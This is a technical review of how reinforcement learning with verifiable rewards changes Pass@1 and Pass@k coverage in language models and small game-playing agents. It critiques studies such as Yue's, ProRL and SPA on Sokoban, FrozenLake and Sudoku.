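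This may explain a discrepancy in Liu's paper. The main text reports no crossovers in 400 simulated cases without fine coverage, while the appendix reports them in 15% of such cases. The example also contradicts Liu's statement that removing the crossover eliminates the whole gain in Pass@1, because the agent at 60% has a large gain and no crossover. That statement, too, is true only with fine coverage.

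Liu also limits how many times the two Pass@k curves can cross. For each success rate r, take the share of tasks that the trained model solves at a rate of r or less, and subtract the same share for the base model. Call the result G(r). The difference in Pass@k, trained minus base, is then

−k ∫ (1 − r)^(k−1) G(r) dr

with r running from 0 to 1. As k grows, the factor (1 − r)^(k−1) shifts the weight steadily towards small r. The curves therefore can't cross more often than G changes sign. In the bug example, training puts more bugs at very low success rates and fewer at middling ones, so G changes sign once and there is at most one crossing.

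The Pass@k curves from before and after training can cross more than once even if training preserves the tasks' order of difficulty, although Liu claims they cannot. Take three tasks with success rates of 0.1%, 5% and 50%, which training changes to 0.2%, 3% and 90%. The order stays the same, but the trained model is ahead at k = 1 (31% versus 18%), behind at k = 20 (50% versus 55%) and ahead again at k = 500 (88% versus 80%). Liu's simulations found no exception in 1,035 cases, but random cases can easily miss one. The claim does hold if there is also a single break-even success rate, with losses only below it and gains only above it. Without that condition, a fall in Pass@64 is little guide to Pass@500.

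### Does training only move along a frontier?

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve, and can only raise success on some tasks by lowering it on others. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one set of weights serves every task.

Liu shows that if each task had its own policy, success on that task would change at a rate proportional to the variance of its reward. Variance is never negative, so no task would get worse and there would be no crossover, though with small groups of attempts, chance could still cause temporary losses. A language model only partly separates its tasks, because they all share its weights but it reads each task before acting. A coding agent that learned to recognize the two kinds of bug from the error message would fix all of them on the first attempt. In Liu's terms, that is a third strategy, at least as good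 as the others on every task, and when one exists, Liu's theorem allows an agent to improve on some tasks without getting worse on others. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a trained agent must lose anything, which depends on how well it learns to tell tasks apart.

The appendix also mistakenly assumes at the start that every strategy has some chance of solving every task. This contradicts the condition that some tasks have only one solver. It would also make fine coverage impossible, because every strategy would then have to succeed less often than average. The proofs of the main results don't use this assumption, so they hold without it.

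There is little evidence from real models. Liu did not train any and relied on Zhou's published curves. In those curves, GRPO lowered Pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems from 69.1% to 68.3%, a difference about as large as the variation between Zhou's training runs.

### Crossovers in real data

Yang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *RLVR Is a Kernel, Not a Function*, offer a stricter test for a crossover. They run both models on the same problems, compute the difference in Pass@k for every k, and draw a 95% confidence band that covers the whole curve at once. They accept a crossover only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k. Using a separate interval for each k would be too lenient, because checking a hundred values of k gives many chances to find one below zero by luck.

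Many visible crossovers fail this test. Yang and colleagues re-examined four trained mathematics models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. All four fell behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74, but three failed the test and the fourth passed only narrowly, before correction for multiple comparisons. A real crossover can also fail the test. For one model, ProRL, Yang and colleagues estimate that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would confirm a real crossover of the observed size only 14% of the time.

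Here too, adding problems helps more than adding attempts. For another model, DeepScaleR, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each would give an 88% chance of detecting the loss at large k. Dividing the same total number of attempts among 1,000 problems would give a 49% chance.

They found clear crossovers in both of these 1.5-billion-parameter models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a generous limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128. It first fell behind between k = 11 and k = 61. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no confirmed crossover on the same problems.

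Which problems does training lose? One simple idea is that a problem's new success rate q depends only on its old rate p, through a curve such as

logit q = β · logit p + γ

where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With β = 1.5 and γ = 1, a problem at 50% rises to 73% and a problem at 1% falls to 0.3%. The break-even point is about 12%, and everything harder gets worse.

Yang and colleagues reject any reasonably smooth curve of this kind. The base model solved two problems from the AIME 2024 contest 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang and colleagues split the attempts into two halves to check that such differences weren't due to chance, and the same problems departed from the curve in the same direction in both halves. The "kernel" in their title is this spread of outcomes for problems that started with equal success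 rates. One possible reason for the spread, based on Liu's model, is that two such problems may depend on different strategies. Yang and colleagues suggest another, which is that training can amplify a wrong answer if it accounts for most of the base model's failures on a problem.

Once Yang and colleagues allow for the spread, hard problems improve on average, and a small minority accounts for the loss. The base model solved 33 of the 1,060 problems at least once that DeepScaleR never solved, while DeepScaleR solved about 12 that the base model never did. Yang and colleagues stress that the crossover disappears without those 33. At k = 128 this must be true, because with 128 attempts per problem no other problem can count against the trained model. DeepScaleR may also have missed some of the 33 by chance.

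The follow-up is more convincing. ProRL had lost 22 problems in an earlier evaluation, and it still failed to solve 13 of them after 4,352 attempts at each. On the competition problems that the two smaller models lost, more than half of the answers were the same wrong answer.

They also trained one small base model in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems. Four GRPO runs fell behind the base model near k = 200 and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at k = 4,096, though only one of these crossovers passed the strict test. A version trained by SFT gained 12 points at k = 1, compared with 23 for one of the GRPO runs, but was still 24 problems ahead of the base model at k = 4,096. GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18 to about 4, and SFT cut it to about 9.

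Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't always preserve Pass@k better than reinforcement learning does. The workshop paper *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that Pass@k fell rapidly during SFT while Pass@1 rose, and that later reinforcement learning didn't restore Pass@k.

If all-failure groups were the main cause, as Zhou's explanation holds, larger groups should move the crossover to a higher k, because they are more likely to include a rare success. In the GRPO runs, the crossover came at k = 214, 178 and 234 for groups of 4, 8 and 16, with no clear trend. These runs lasted only 100 updates, so they are weak evidence against that explanation.

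### Ten steps in a row

Yang and colleagues tested only models that answer in a single turn. For agents, there is another reason to doubt Liu's conclusion. Liu treats an agent's skill at each strategy as fixed, but training can also improve that skill, and small improvements multiply over many turns.

Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and the agent gets each one right half the time, independently. It completes all ten in 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, of attempts, and its Pass@64 is about 6%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the agent completes the task in 10.7% of attempts and its Pass@64 is above 99%. Before training, the agent often got individual steps right but almost never completed the whole trajectory. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of single actions with whole trajectories is consistent with this.

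Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the idea on calculations in four invented algebraic systems, one based on the Rubik's Cube. They trained several models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% were solved at least one time in eight after training, with an average success rate of about 60%. A jump that large is unlikely to be luck. Success on a whole problem also tracked the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

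*Understanding Diversity Collapse* supports the same conclusion for ordinary reasoning problems. Limiting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised Pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

Pass@k can rise even when training narrows the agent's choice of strategy, if the agent also becomes better at carrying out each strategy. In the coding agent example, suppose each strategy now takes ten steps. Training still raises the probability of picking A from 60% to 99%, but it also raises the success rate at each step from 50% to 80%. The agent then picks B 40 times less often, but is 110 times more likely to succeed when it does. As a result, Pass@64 rises from 2.5% to 6.6% on B bugs and from 3.4% to 81% over all bugs. In Liu's model, Pass@64 on B bugs could only have fallen, because skills are fixed.

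Small losses at each step multiply too, as in the three-turn example in the first section. The exact figures also depend on the steps being independent. An agent that can notice and undo a mistake will succeed more often than the product of its per-step success probabilities, while one that gets stuck after a mistake may gain less from better individual steps.

The agent also can't easily learn these skills from the ten-step task itself, because at a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight attempts contains a success. The improvement has to come from shorter or easier tasks that use the same steps, as it did for Wang and colleagues, or from a reward for partial progress. Learning from other tasks requires shared weights, which also make it possible for training on one task to make the agent worse at another.

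## The reversal first seen in mathematics and code

The practice of judging a reinforcement-learning run by its Pass@k at large k comes mainly from research on models that answer in a single turn. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtook their versions trained with reinforcement learning at large k in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They wrote that two earlier teams had noticed something similar but had each tested only one model.

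### The original comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Another team had trained each model with GRPO, without prior SFT, rewarding only correct final answers. The six benchmarks ranged from primary-school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American contest. Yue and colleagues drew 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME.

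The base models caught up with the trained models when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, known for their results on the AIME math contest, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models there but fell behind as k grew. The programming results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses can't explain them because a program has to pass every test.

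Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
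| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the first 150 training steps raised Pass@1 by 15 points and lowered Pass@256 by less than one point, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised Pass@1 by only three more points and lowered Pass@256 by about 36 more problems.

The reversal was less consistent across training methods than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, with GRPO at step 150. On the new problems, three had a Pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1%, and the other three were up to two points below it. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six matched or beat the base model at k = 256. So the evidence for a reversal comes mostly from the models that other teams trained and from the later part of this one GRPO run.

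### Were the solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had added no new ways of reasoning, and that the base model limited what the trained model could solve. They first compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

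These counts are small. If two equally good models differed on four problems, all four would favor the same model 12.5% of the time. The AIME list does show that the evaluators detected no gain from training on that contest, which matters more for their argument than the four losses.

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a text has low perplexity when the model assigns its tokens high probability. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, about as low as the most typical of the base model's own answers. This suggests that training had not produced an unfamiliar style of reasoning, but the test covered only two AIME problems. Low perplexity also doesn't show how many attempts the base model would need to reach a correct answer, since even a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of only about 1 in 10^79.

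Lower entropy, which can make the trained model sample some solutions too rarely at the chosen temperature, explains only part of its loss in Pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

The contrast with distillation is probably their best evidence that the limit isn't simply due to the model's size. In distillation, a model learns by SFT from a stronger model's written solutions, whereas their reinforcement learning reinforced only what the model had sampled itself. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model at every k they plotted.

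### Falling, then recovering

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained on GURU, a much broader dataset of 92,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and the simulation of program runs. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with 16 attempts per problem and no entropy bonus.

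In the 7-billion-parameter model, Pass@k at the largest k fell sharply until about step 160, while Pass@1 rose. After that, both rose slowly. Entropy also dropped quickly until step 160, then levelled off. Step 160 was the end of the first pass through the data, and an engineer who stopped training there would have seen the narrowing but not the later rise in Pass@k.

Yue and colleagues' run shows no such recovery by step 450. By then, at 128 problems per step, it had gone through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas Cheng and colleagues' run made three passes. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, once a problem has produced a correct attempt, more training on it adds almost nothing to Pass@k at large k and can do harm. But the repetition is only a plausible cause of the missing recovery, because the two runs also differed in tasks, batch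 size and sampling settings.

Coverage can also rise first and then fall. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) followed a run in which coverage on two mathematics benchmarks rose at intermediate checkpoints but ended below its starting level. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also describes training in two stages and argues for longer training, with updates that only make the worse attempts less probable. A single before-and-after comparison can miss any of these changes in direction.

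Cheng and colleagues found that whether a trained model still beat its base model at large k depended on the task and the size of the model. On the AIME, the smaller trained model fell behind its base model at k = 64, while the larger one stayed ahead throughout the range they sampled. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, both trained models solved more than their base models even at large k. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains far fewer such puzzles than mathematics problems, so reinforcement learning has more to add.

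Model size alone doesn't prevent a crossover, because one of the AIME specialists that Yue and colleagues tested also had 32 billion parameters. Sampling settings may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues' standard evaluation used a fairly low top-p of 0.7, and raising either top-p or the temperature improved Pass@k at large k.

### Long training and what ProRL gained

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that longer training could find solutions the base model missed even with extensive sampling. They used a modified GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To keep the policy from settling too early, they penalized it for moving away from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. Cheng and colleagues describe the gains as largest where the base model had struggled.

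Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, then compared the model with its base model question by question. They used 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, factual knowledge and puzzles, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

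Both accounts of ProRL are therefore partly right. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the first version stayed ahead of the base model at every k tested. On another graph-colouring task, it was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting the legs of a group of animals, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, it solved 25 of the 30 problems and the base model solved 28.

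Losses outnumbered gains in all eight trained models that Wu and colleagues tallied, although sometimes only slightly. One 14-billion-parameter model lost 23 questions and gained 16. If it were equally good before and after training, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. ProRL lost 175 and gained 48, which is far too uneven to be chance.

Coverage can also rise in a model that has learned little new. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints on primary-school mathematics. Its Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its Pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still concluded that training had only made the model better at using abilities it already had, partly because simple classifiers trained to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity worked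 about equally well at every checkpoint. The benchmark also left little room for new solutions, since the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts at the start.

### Does earlier finetuning cause the loss?

ProRL's base model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such training causes the later loss. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved checkpoints. They then trained copies of these checkpoints on primary-school mathematics using SFT, GRPO, or SFT followed by GRPO.

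Applying GRPO directly to pretrained checkpoints raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32. On a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens of text, Pass@1 rose from about 2% to 18%, although some runs on such early checkpoints failed to improve. In the two-stage version, SFT raised Pass@32 considerably. GRPO then lowered it slightly relative to the SFT model, but not relative to the pretrained checkpoint, while Pass@1 kept rising. The proposed explanation is that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so GRPO refined those solutions and gave the model little incentive to find others.

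Bansal and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is largely a side effect of earlier SFT. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' main comparison had no separate SFT stage and still fell behind. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at k = 32, and many of the crossovers reported earlier occurred at larger k, so a direct GRPO run that looks like an expansion at k = 32 could still trail at k = 256.

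The starting checkpoints may also have had more to gain from learning the format. Bansal and colleagues gave the pretrained checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt because these models couldn't reliably follow instructions. They gave the trained models none. On harder competition problems, direct GRPO worked less well until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not its gain from reinforcement learning.

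The number of example solutions matters too. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT was better than direct GRPO at Pass@32, but with only one, it was no better after the earliest checkpoints. Wu and colleagues saw a similar advantage for SFT using one base model and one dataset. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the SFT model, but with 256 attempts the SFT model scored 67%, compared with 55%.

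Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, compared the stages in another way in September 2026. They took 100 contest problems and produced variants of each by rewording it, changing its numbers and translating it. A model received up to 224 attempts spread over the original and its variants, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The only model in the study trained by reinforcement learning was DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which Li and colleagues compared with a version of the same base model that they had finetuned themselves:

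| | Base model | SFT | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, one attempt | 2.8% | 17.0% | 22.8% |
| AMC, 224 attempts | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| AIME, one attempt | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AIME, 224 attempts | 15% | 45% | 37% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning clearly beat the SFT model only on the easier AMC problems, and only at one attempt. At 224 attempts it trailed the SFT model, but by less than the margin of error. It solved more than twice as many AIME problems as the base model, but DeepSeek had finetuned it before the reinforcement learning, so SFT could explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues didn't test the checkpoint where its reinforcement learning began, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning widened or narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

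### A few solutions from a teacher

If reinforcement learning can't learn from problems the model never solves, a few worked solutions might help it start. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts a first success took. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model being trained had solved only after many attempts and ten that it had not solved. After a short SFT stage on these solutions, they ran GRPO on problems of a suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

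Average Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models on two years of the AIME and on MATH500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but raised Pass@256 by about 14 points for one Qwen model and lowered it by about 15 for Llama. Two teams using the same method on different base models could easily have reached opposite conclusions about whether it narrows a model's exploration.

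The curriculum's gains were too large to be mostly luck. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all its attempts at a test problem, the trained versions solved 226. Unsolved cases fell to 350 overall, which implies that the trained versions failed in only 38 cases that the base models had solved. (The counts for individual models are less reliable. For one model the paper lists 86 unsolved problems, while its Pass@256 figures imply 53.) The gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone, since the method also used solutions from a teacher. It supports Yue and colleagues' observation that outside solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve, and shows that only a few dozen may be needed.

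### From single answers to agents

These experiments, all on models with at most 32 billion parameters, show that for single-turn tasks, coverage on mathematics often shrinks while Pass@1 rises, but not that it must. The zebra puzzles and some of ProRL's puzzles are counterexamples, and they fit Liu's theory only if some training goes beyond choosing among fixed strategies.

Yue and colleagues suggested that their finding might not carry over to agents. In their account, training relies on the base model to propose sensible attempts, because a language model can write so many different texts that random exploration would almost never find a correct solution. An attempt that departs far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so the updates mostly strengthen what the base model already does. Agents might escape this limit because interacting with an environment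 could give them new experience to learn from.

In a single-turn mathematics problem, the model writes every token after the question and has to guess any fact it doesn't know. An agent can look the fact up, which adds text to the trajectory that the model might never have written. Training that improves the first search can therefore lead the agent to later situations that the base model almost never encountered, and the next update can reinforce successes in those situations.

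The same dependence can also make narrowing more harmful. If training leads an agent to begin nearly all of its 64 attempts with the same query, and that query returns an unhelpful page, those attempts may all lack the same information. A mathematics model that always opens its answer the same way can still change its approach in the next paragraph, because its next step doesn't depend on a result from outside its own text.

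## Narrowing in unfamiliar environments: Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku

The main evidence that agents can narrow during training comes from the grid games mentioned in the first section. Chen and colleagues studied these games in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, released in October 2025 under a different title and revised in 2026. They call the fall in Pass@8 "exploration collapse" and attribute it to boards that look unfamiliar to the model. Both Pass@1 and Pass@8 rose when they taught the model how the game works before rewarding it for winning.

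### Three small games

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The model sees the warehouse as text. This board comes from RAGEN's *Sokoban Environment*, a documentation page for the training software that Chen and colleagues built on:

```
######
#__P_#
#_XO_#
###__#
######
######
```

P is the player, X a box, O a target and # a wall. The player can push a box but can't pull it. Moving left, left, down and right solves this board. Moving down and then left pushes the box against the left-hand wall, and no later move can bring it back to the target.

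In FrozenLake, the player must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The Sudoku puzzles are 4×4 grids with six empty cells. In all three games, the agent can send several moves in one turn.

Chen and colleagues trained four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sokoban boards were 6×6 with one box. FrozenLake boards were 4×4, or 6×6 for the largest model because the smaller boards might have been too easy for it. They trained with PPO for 1,000 steps, with a batch size of 32 and eight attempts at each puzzle. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on a single H100 chip.

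### How ordinary training changed the scores

The table gives the success rates before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, in percent.

| Model | Sokoban, Pass@1 | Sokoban, Pass@8 | FrozenLake, Pass@1 | FrozenLake, Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
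| Qwen2.5, 3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed in both games, solving fewer puzzles after training but solving them much more consistently. If each Sokoban score comes from 256 puzzles, as the figures suggest, the model solved 121 of them at least once in eight attempts before training and 87 afterwards. Its average success rate on the puzzles it solved at least once, calculated as Pass@1 divided by Pass@8, rose from 34% to 75% in Sokoban and from 35% to 72% in FrozenLake.

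In unfamiliar games, Pass@1 rose in all eight cases, while Pass@8 fell in five, barely moved in one and rose in two. With 256 puzzles per score, a difference of less than about eight points could be luck, so only four of the falls and one of the rises in Pass@8 are clear. Chen and colleagues write that Pass@8 consistently deteriorates in these games, which is too strong for the table as a whole.

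In Sokoban, all four models finished with a Pass@8 between 34% and 40%, although they had started between 26% and 47%. Whether Pass@8 rose or fell therefore depended mostly on where the model started. Every run may have settled on a simple routine that solves about a third of the boards, which would help a model that could solve only a quarter of them and hurt one that could solve nearly half. Chen and colleagues don't report what routines the agents learned, so this is a guess.

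In Sudoku, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost the few successes it had, with Pass@1 falling from 1.6% to zero and Pass@8 from 11.3% to zero. Three other models solved nothing before training and almost nothing after it. These results differ from the pattern of a slight rise in Pass@1 and a fall in Pass@8, although the paper groups Sudoku with the games that show it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also fell to zero on both measures in Sokoban and FrozenLake when Chen and colleagues replaced PPO with ordinary GRPO.

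Pass@1 and Pass@8 both rose in the household chores of ALFWorld and the online shop of WebShop, with Pass@8 quickly approaching 100%. This differs from the grid games, but an agent can lose variety while its Pass@8 stays near 100%.

Chen and colleagues say they reported single runs because their computing power was limited, and that they repeated the experiment across models and games instead. This repetition supports the claim that narrowing can happen, since four clear falls are unlikely to come from bad luck with the puzzles. The main Sokoban run takes 12 hours on one chip, so other teams could repeat it without much computing power.

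### Are unfamiliar boards the cause?

Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to how the environments' states are written. A state is the situation at one moment of the game, such as the positions of the player, box and target. ALFWorld's states are in ordinary English, while Sokoban's are rows of symbols that the model has probably seldom seen arranged this way.

They measured this with the perplexity of the state description under the 1.5-billion-parameter model before training. A Sokoban cell can have seven values, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of 7. The measured perplexity was 163.9, because the model gave most of its probability to text that doesn't belong on a Sokoban board.

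| Environment | Possible values per cell | Perplexity | Perplexity with a plainer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7 | 163.9 | 19.6 |
| FrozenLake | 6 | 187.1 | 15.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 15.5 | 7.3 |
| WebShop | – | 11.7 | – |
| ALFWorld | – | 6.0 | – |

The pattern fits the diagnosis only loosely. Sudoku's perplexity is close to WebShop's, yet ordinary training failed completely on Sudoku. The model learned well from the Sokoban description with a perplexity of 19.6, although that description is less familiar than the raw Sudoku grid by this measure. Chen and colleagues compare perplexity in the grid games with that of random guessing among a handful of symbols. For ALFWorld and WebShop, they compare it with random guessing among the model's whole vocabulary, a baseline that almost any English text would beat. They describe perplexity as a proxy for how familiar the text is, not as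 a measure of the environment's difficulty.

An environment can be hard to explore even when its text is easy to read. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO training in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory that communicates in English. The agent kept repeating failed behaviour instead of working out why it had failed, and its score stopped improving. The paper attributes this to the model's confidence in prior knowledge that didn't match the environment's rules. This suggests that a model can understand the text and still be wrong about what its actions do, although the run shows stagnation rather than narrowing.

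Changing how the board is described is a better test than comparing environments, because the game stays the same. Chen and colleagues added a sentence giving the coordinates of the important objects to each Sokoban and FrozenLake board, for example "Player (P) is at (4,3)". For Sudoku, they listed the empty cells. They call this state estimation, although the simulator supplies the correct coordinates and the agent doesn't have to estimate them.

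With coordinates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a Pass@1 of 52.7% on Sokoban, twice that of ordinary training, and its Pass@8 rose during training from 43.8% to 53.9%. On Sudoku, its Pass@8 rose from almost zero to 72.3%. But exploration still narrowed on FrozenLake, where Pass@8 fell from 51.2% to 34.8%, and in the 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, where Pass@8 fell from 39.3% to 27.7%. The plainer description clearly helped the agent learn, but it didn't reliably prevent narrowing.

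The coordinates also have to be correct. When Chen and colleagues kept the sentence but filled in random coordinates at each step, both success rates stayed low, so the familiar wording and lower perplexity can't be the whole reason for the improvement. This is a harsh test, though, because random coordinates contradict the board printed above them, and an agent given false positions may do worse than one given none.

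*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) improved Sokoban training without making the board easier to read. Performance got worse during an ordinary run with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. Training went better when the researchers replaced half the puzzles with a variant in which the agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal using at most two more actions than the shortest solution. They made the variant's boards slightly smaller to offset the stricter rule, so easier puzzles might explain some of the improvement. Still, the result makes it less likely that unfamiliar text is the only problem with ordinary Sokoban training.

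### Learning the rules before playing for reward

Coordinates show the agent where things are but not what will happen when it moves, so Chen and colleagues added a training stage that teaches the model to predict the next state. They call the whole method SPA, for Self-Experience Agent. It is meant to give the agent a world model, an internal grasp of how the environment responds to actions.

First, the untrained model plays the game. Before each action, it writes the current state, optionally a plan, and the state it predicts it will reach. Its descriptions are often wrong, so the training program replaces both states with the true ones from the simulator and keeps the model's plan and action. SFT then trains the model on 1,280 of these corrected examples. No stronger model provides solutions, and the examples don't have to come from successful games. Finally, ordinary PPO training begins,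 with the coordinates still in the prompt.

The agent writes the prediction as part of its reasoning but doesn't use it to simulate several moves and choose the best. Chen and colleagues treat the world model as a better starting point for reinforcement learning, not as a planning tool.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the results were as follows. Each pair gives Pass@1 and Pass@8 in percent.

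| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| With coordinates | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| With coordinates and a reward for predictions | 44.5 / 50.0 | 37.7 / 43.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SPA, after SFT only | 8.3 / 36.7 | 9.8 / 43.8 | 3.5 / 24.2 |
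| SPA, complete | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

SPA beat ordinary training on both measures for all four models in all three games. In Sokoban and FrozenLake, its Pass@8 ended 19 to 35 points above the untrained model's, far more than chance differences between puzzles would produce. SPA also worked with GRPO, reaching a Pass@8 of 52.5% on Sokoban and 80.6% on FrozenLake.

The SFT stage made the agent worse. In Sokoban, it halved Pass@1 and lowered Pass@8 by about 11 points. The benefit appeared only during the reinforcement learning that followed, so a team that tested the model right after SFT would probably have abandoned the method.

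The row with a reward for predictions gives results for Chen and colleagues' version of VAGEN, an earlier method that rewards the agent for correct descriptions and predictions while it learns to win. They suggest that this extra reward interferes with the reward for winning, whereas SPA keeps the two kinds of learning separate. The Sudoku results fit this explanation, since the agent learned well with coordinates alone but not at all when the extra reward was added. However, the extra reward helped in FrozenLake, and Chen and colleagues warn that their version may not show VAGEN's best performance.

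On the Sokoban boards that the finished SPA agent solved at least once, it succeeded in about 86% of its attempts, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Pass@8 rose because the agent could solve many more boards, not because it was trying something different each time. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that SPA makes the agent explore more. They accept part of this point, describing the result as more useful exploration, not simply more of it. They found that SPA's agents visited fewer states overall but more that lie on a path to success.

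GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger OpenAI model with no training on the games, scored a Pass@1 of 45.8% on Sokoban, lower than the small SPA agent. Given eight attempts per board, it solved 84.4% of the Sokoban boards and all of the FrozenLake boards, compared with 69.5% and 75% for SPA. The paper's claim that small models can surpass a model of 20 billion parameters is therefore true of Pass@1 but not of Pass@8 in these two games.

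### Which parts of the recipe matter

Chen and colleagues changed one part of SPA at a time and repeated the Sokoban training with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These tests also used single runs.

| SFT before reinforcement learning with coordinates | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| True states, one pass through the data | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| True states, five passes | 59.8% | 69.5% |
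| The model's own guesses about the states | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| Random actions, one pass | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Random actions, five passes | 20.2% | 50.0% |

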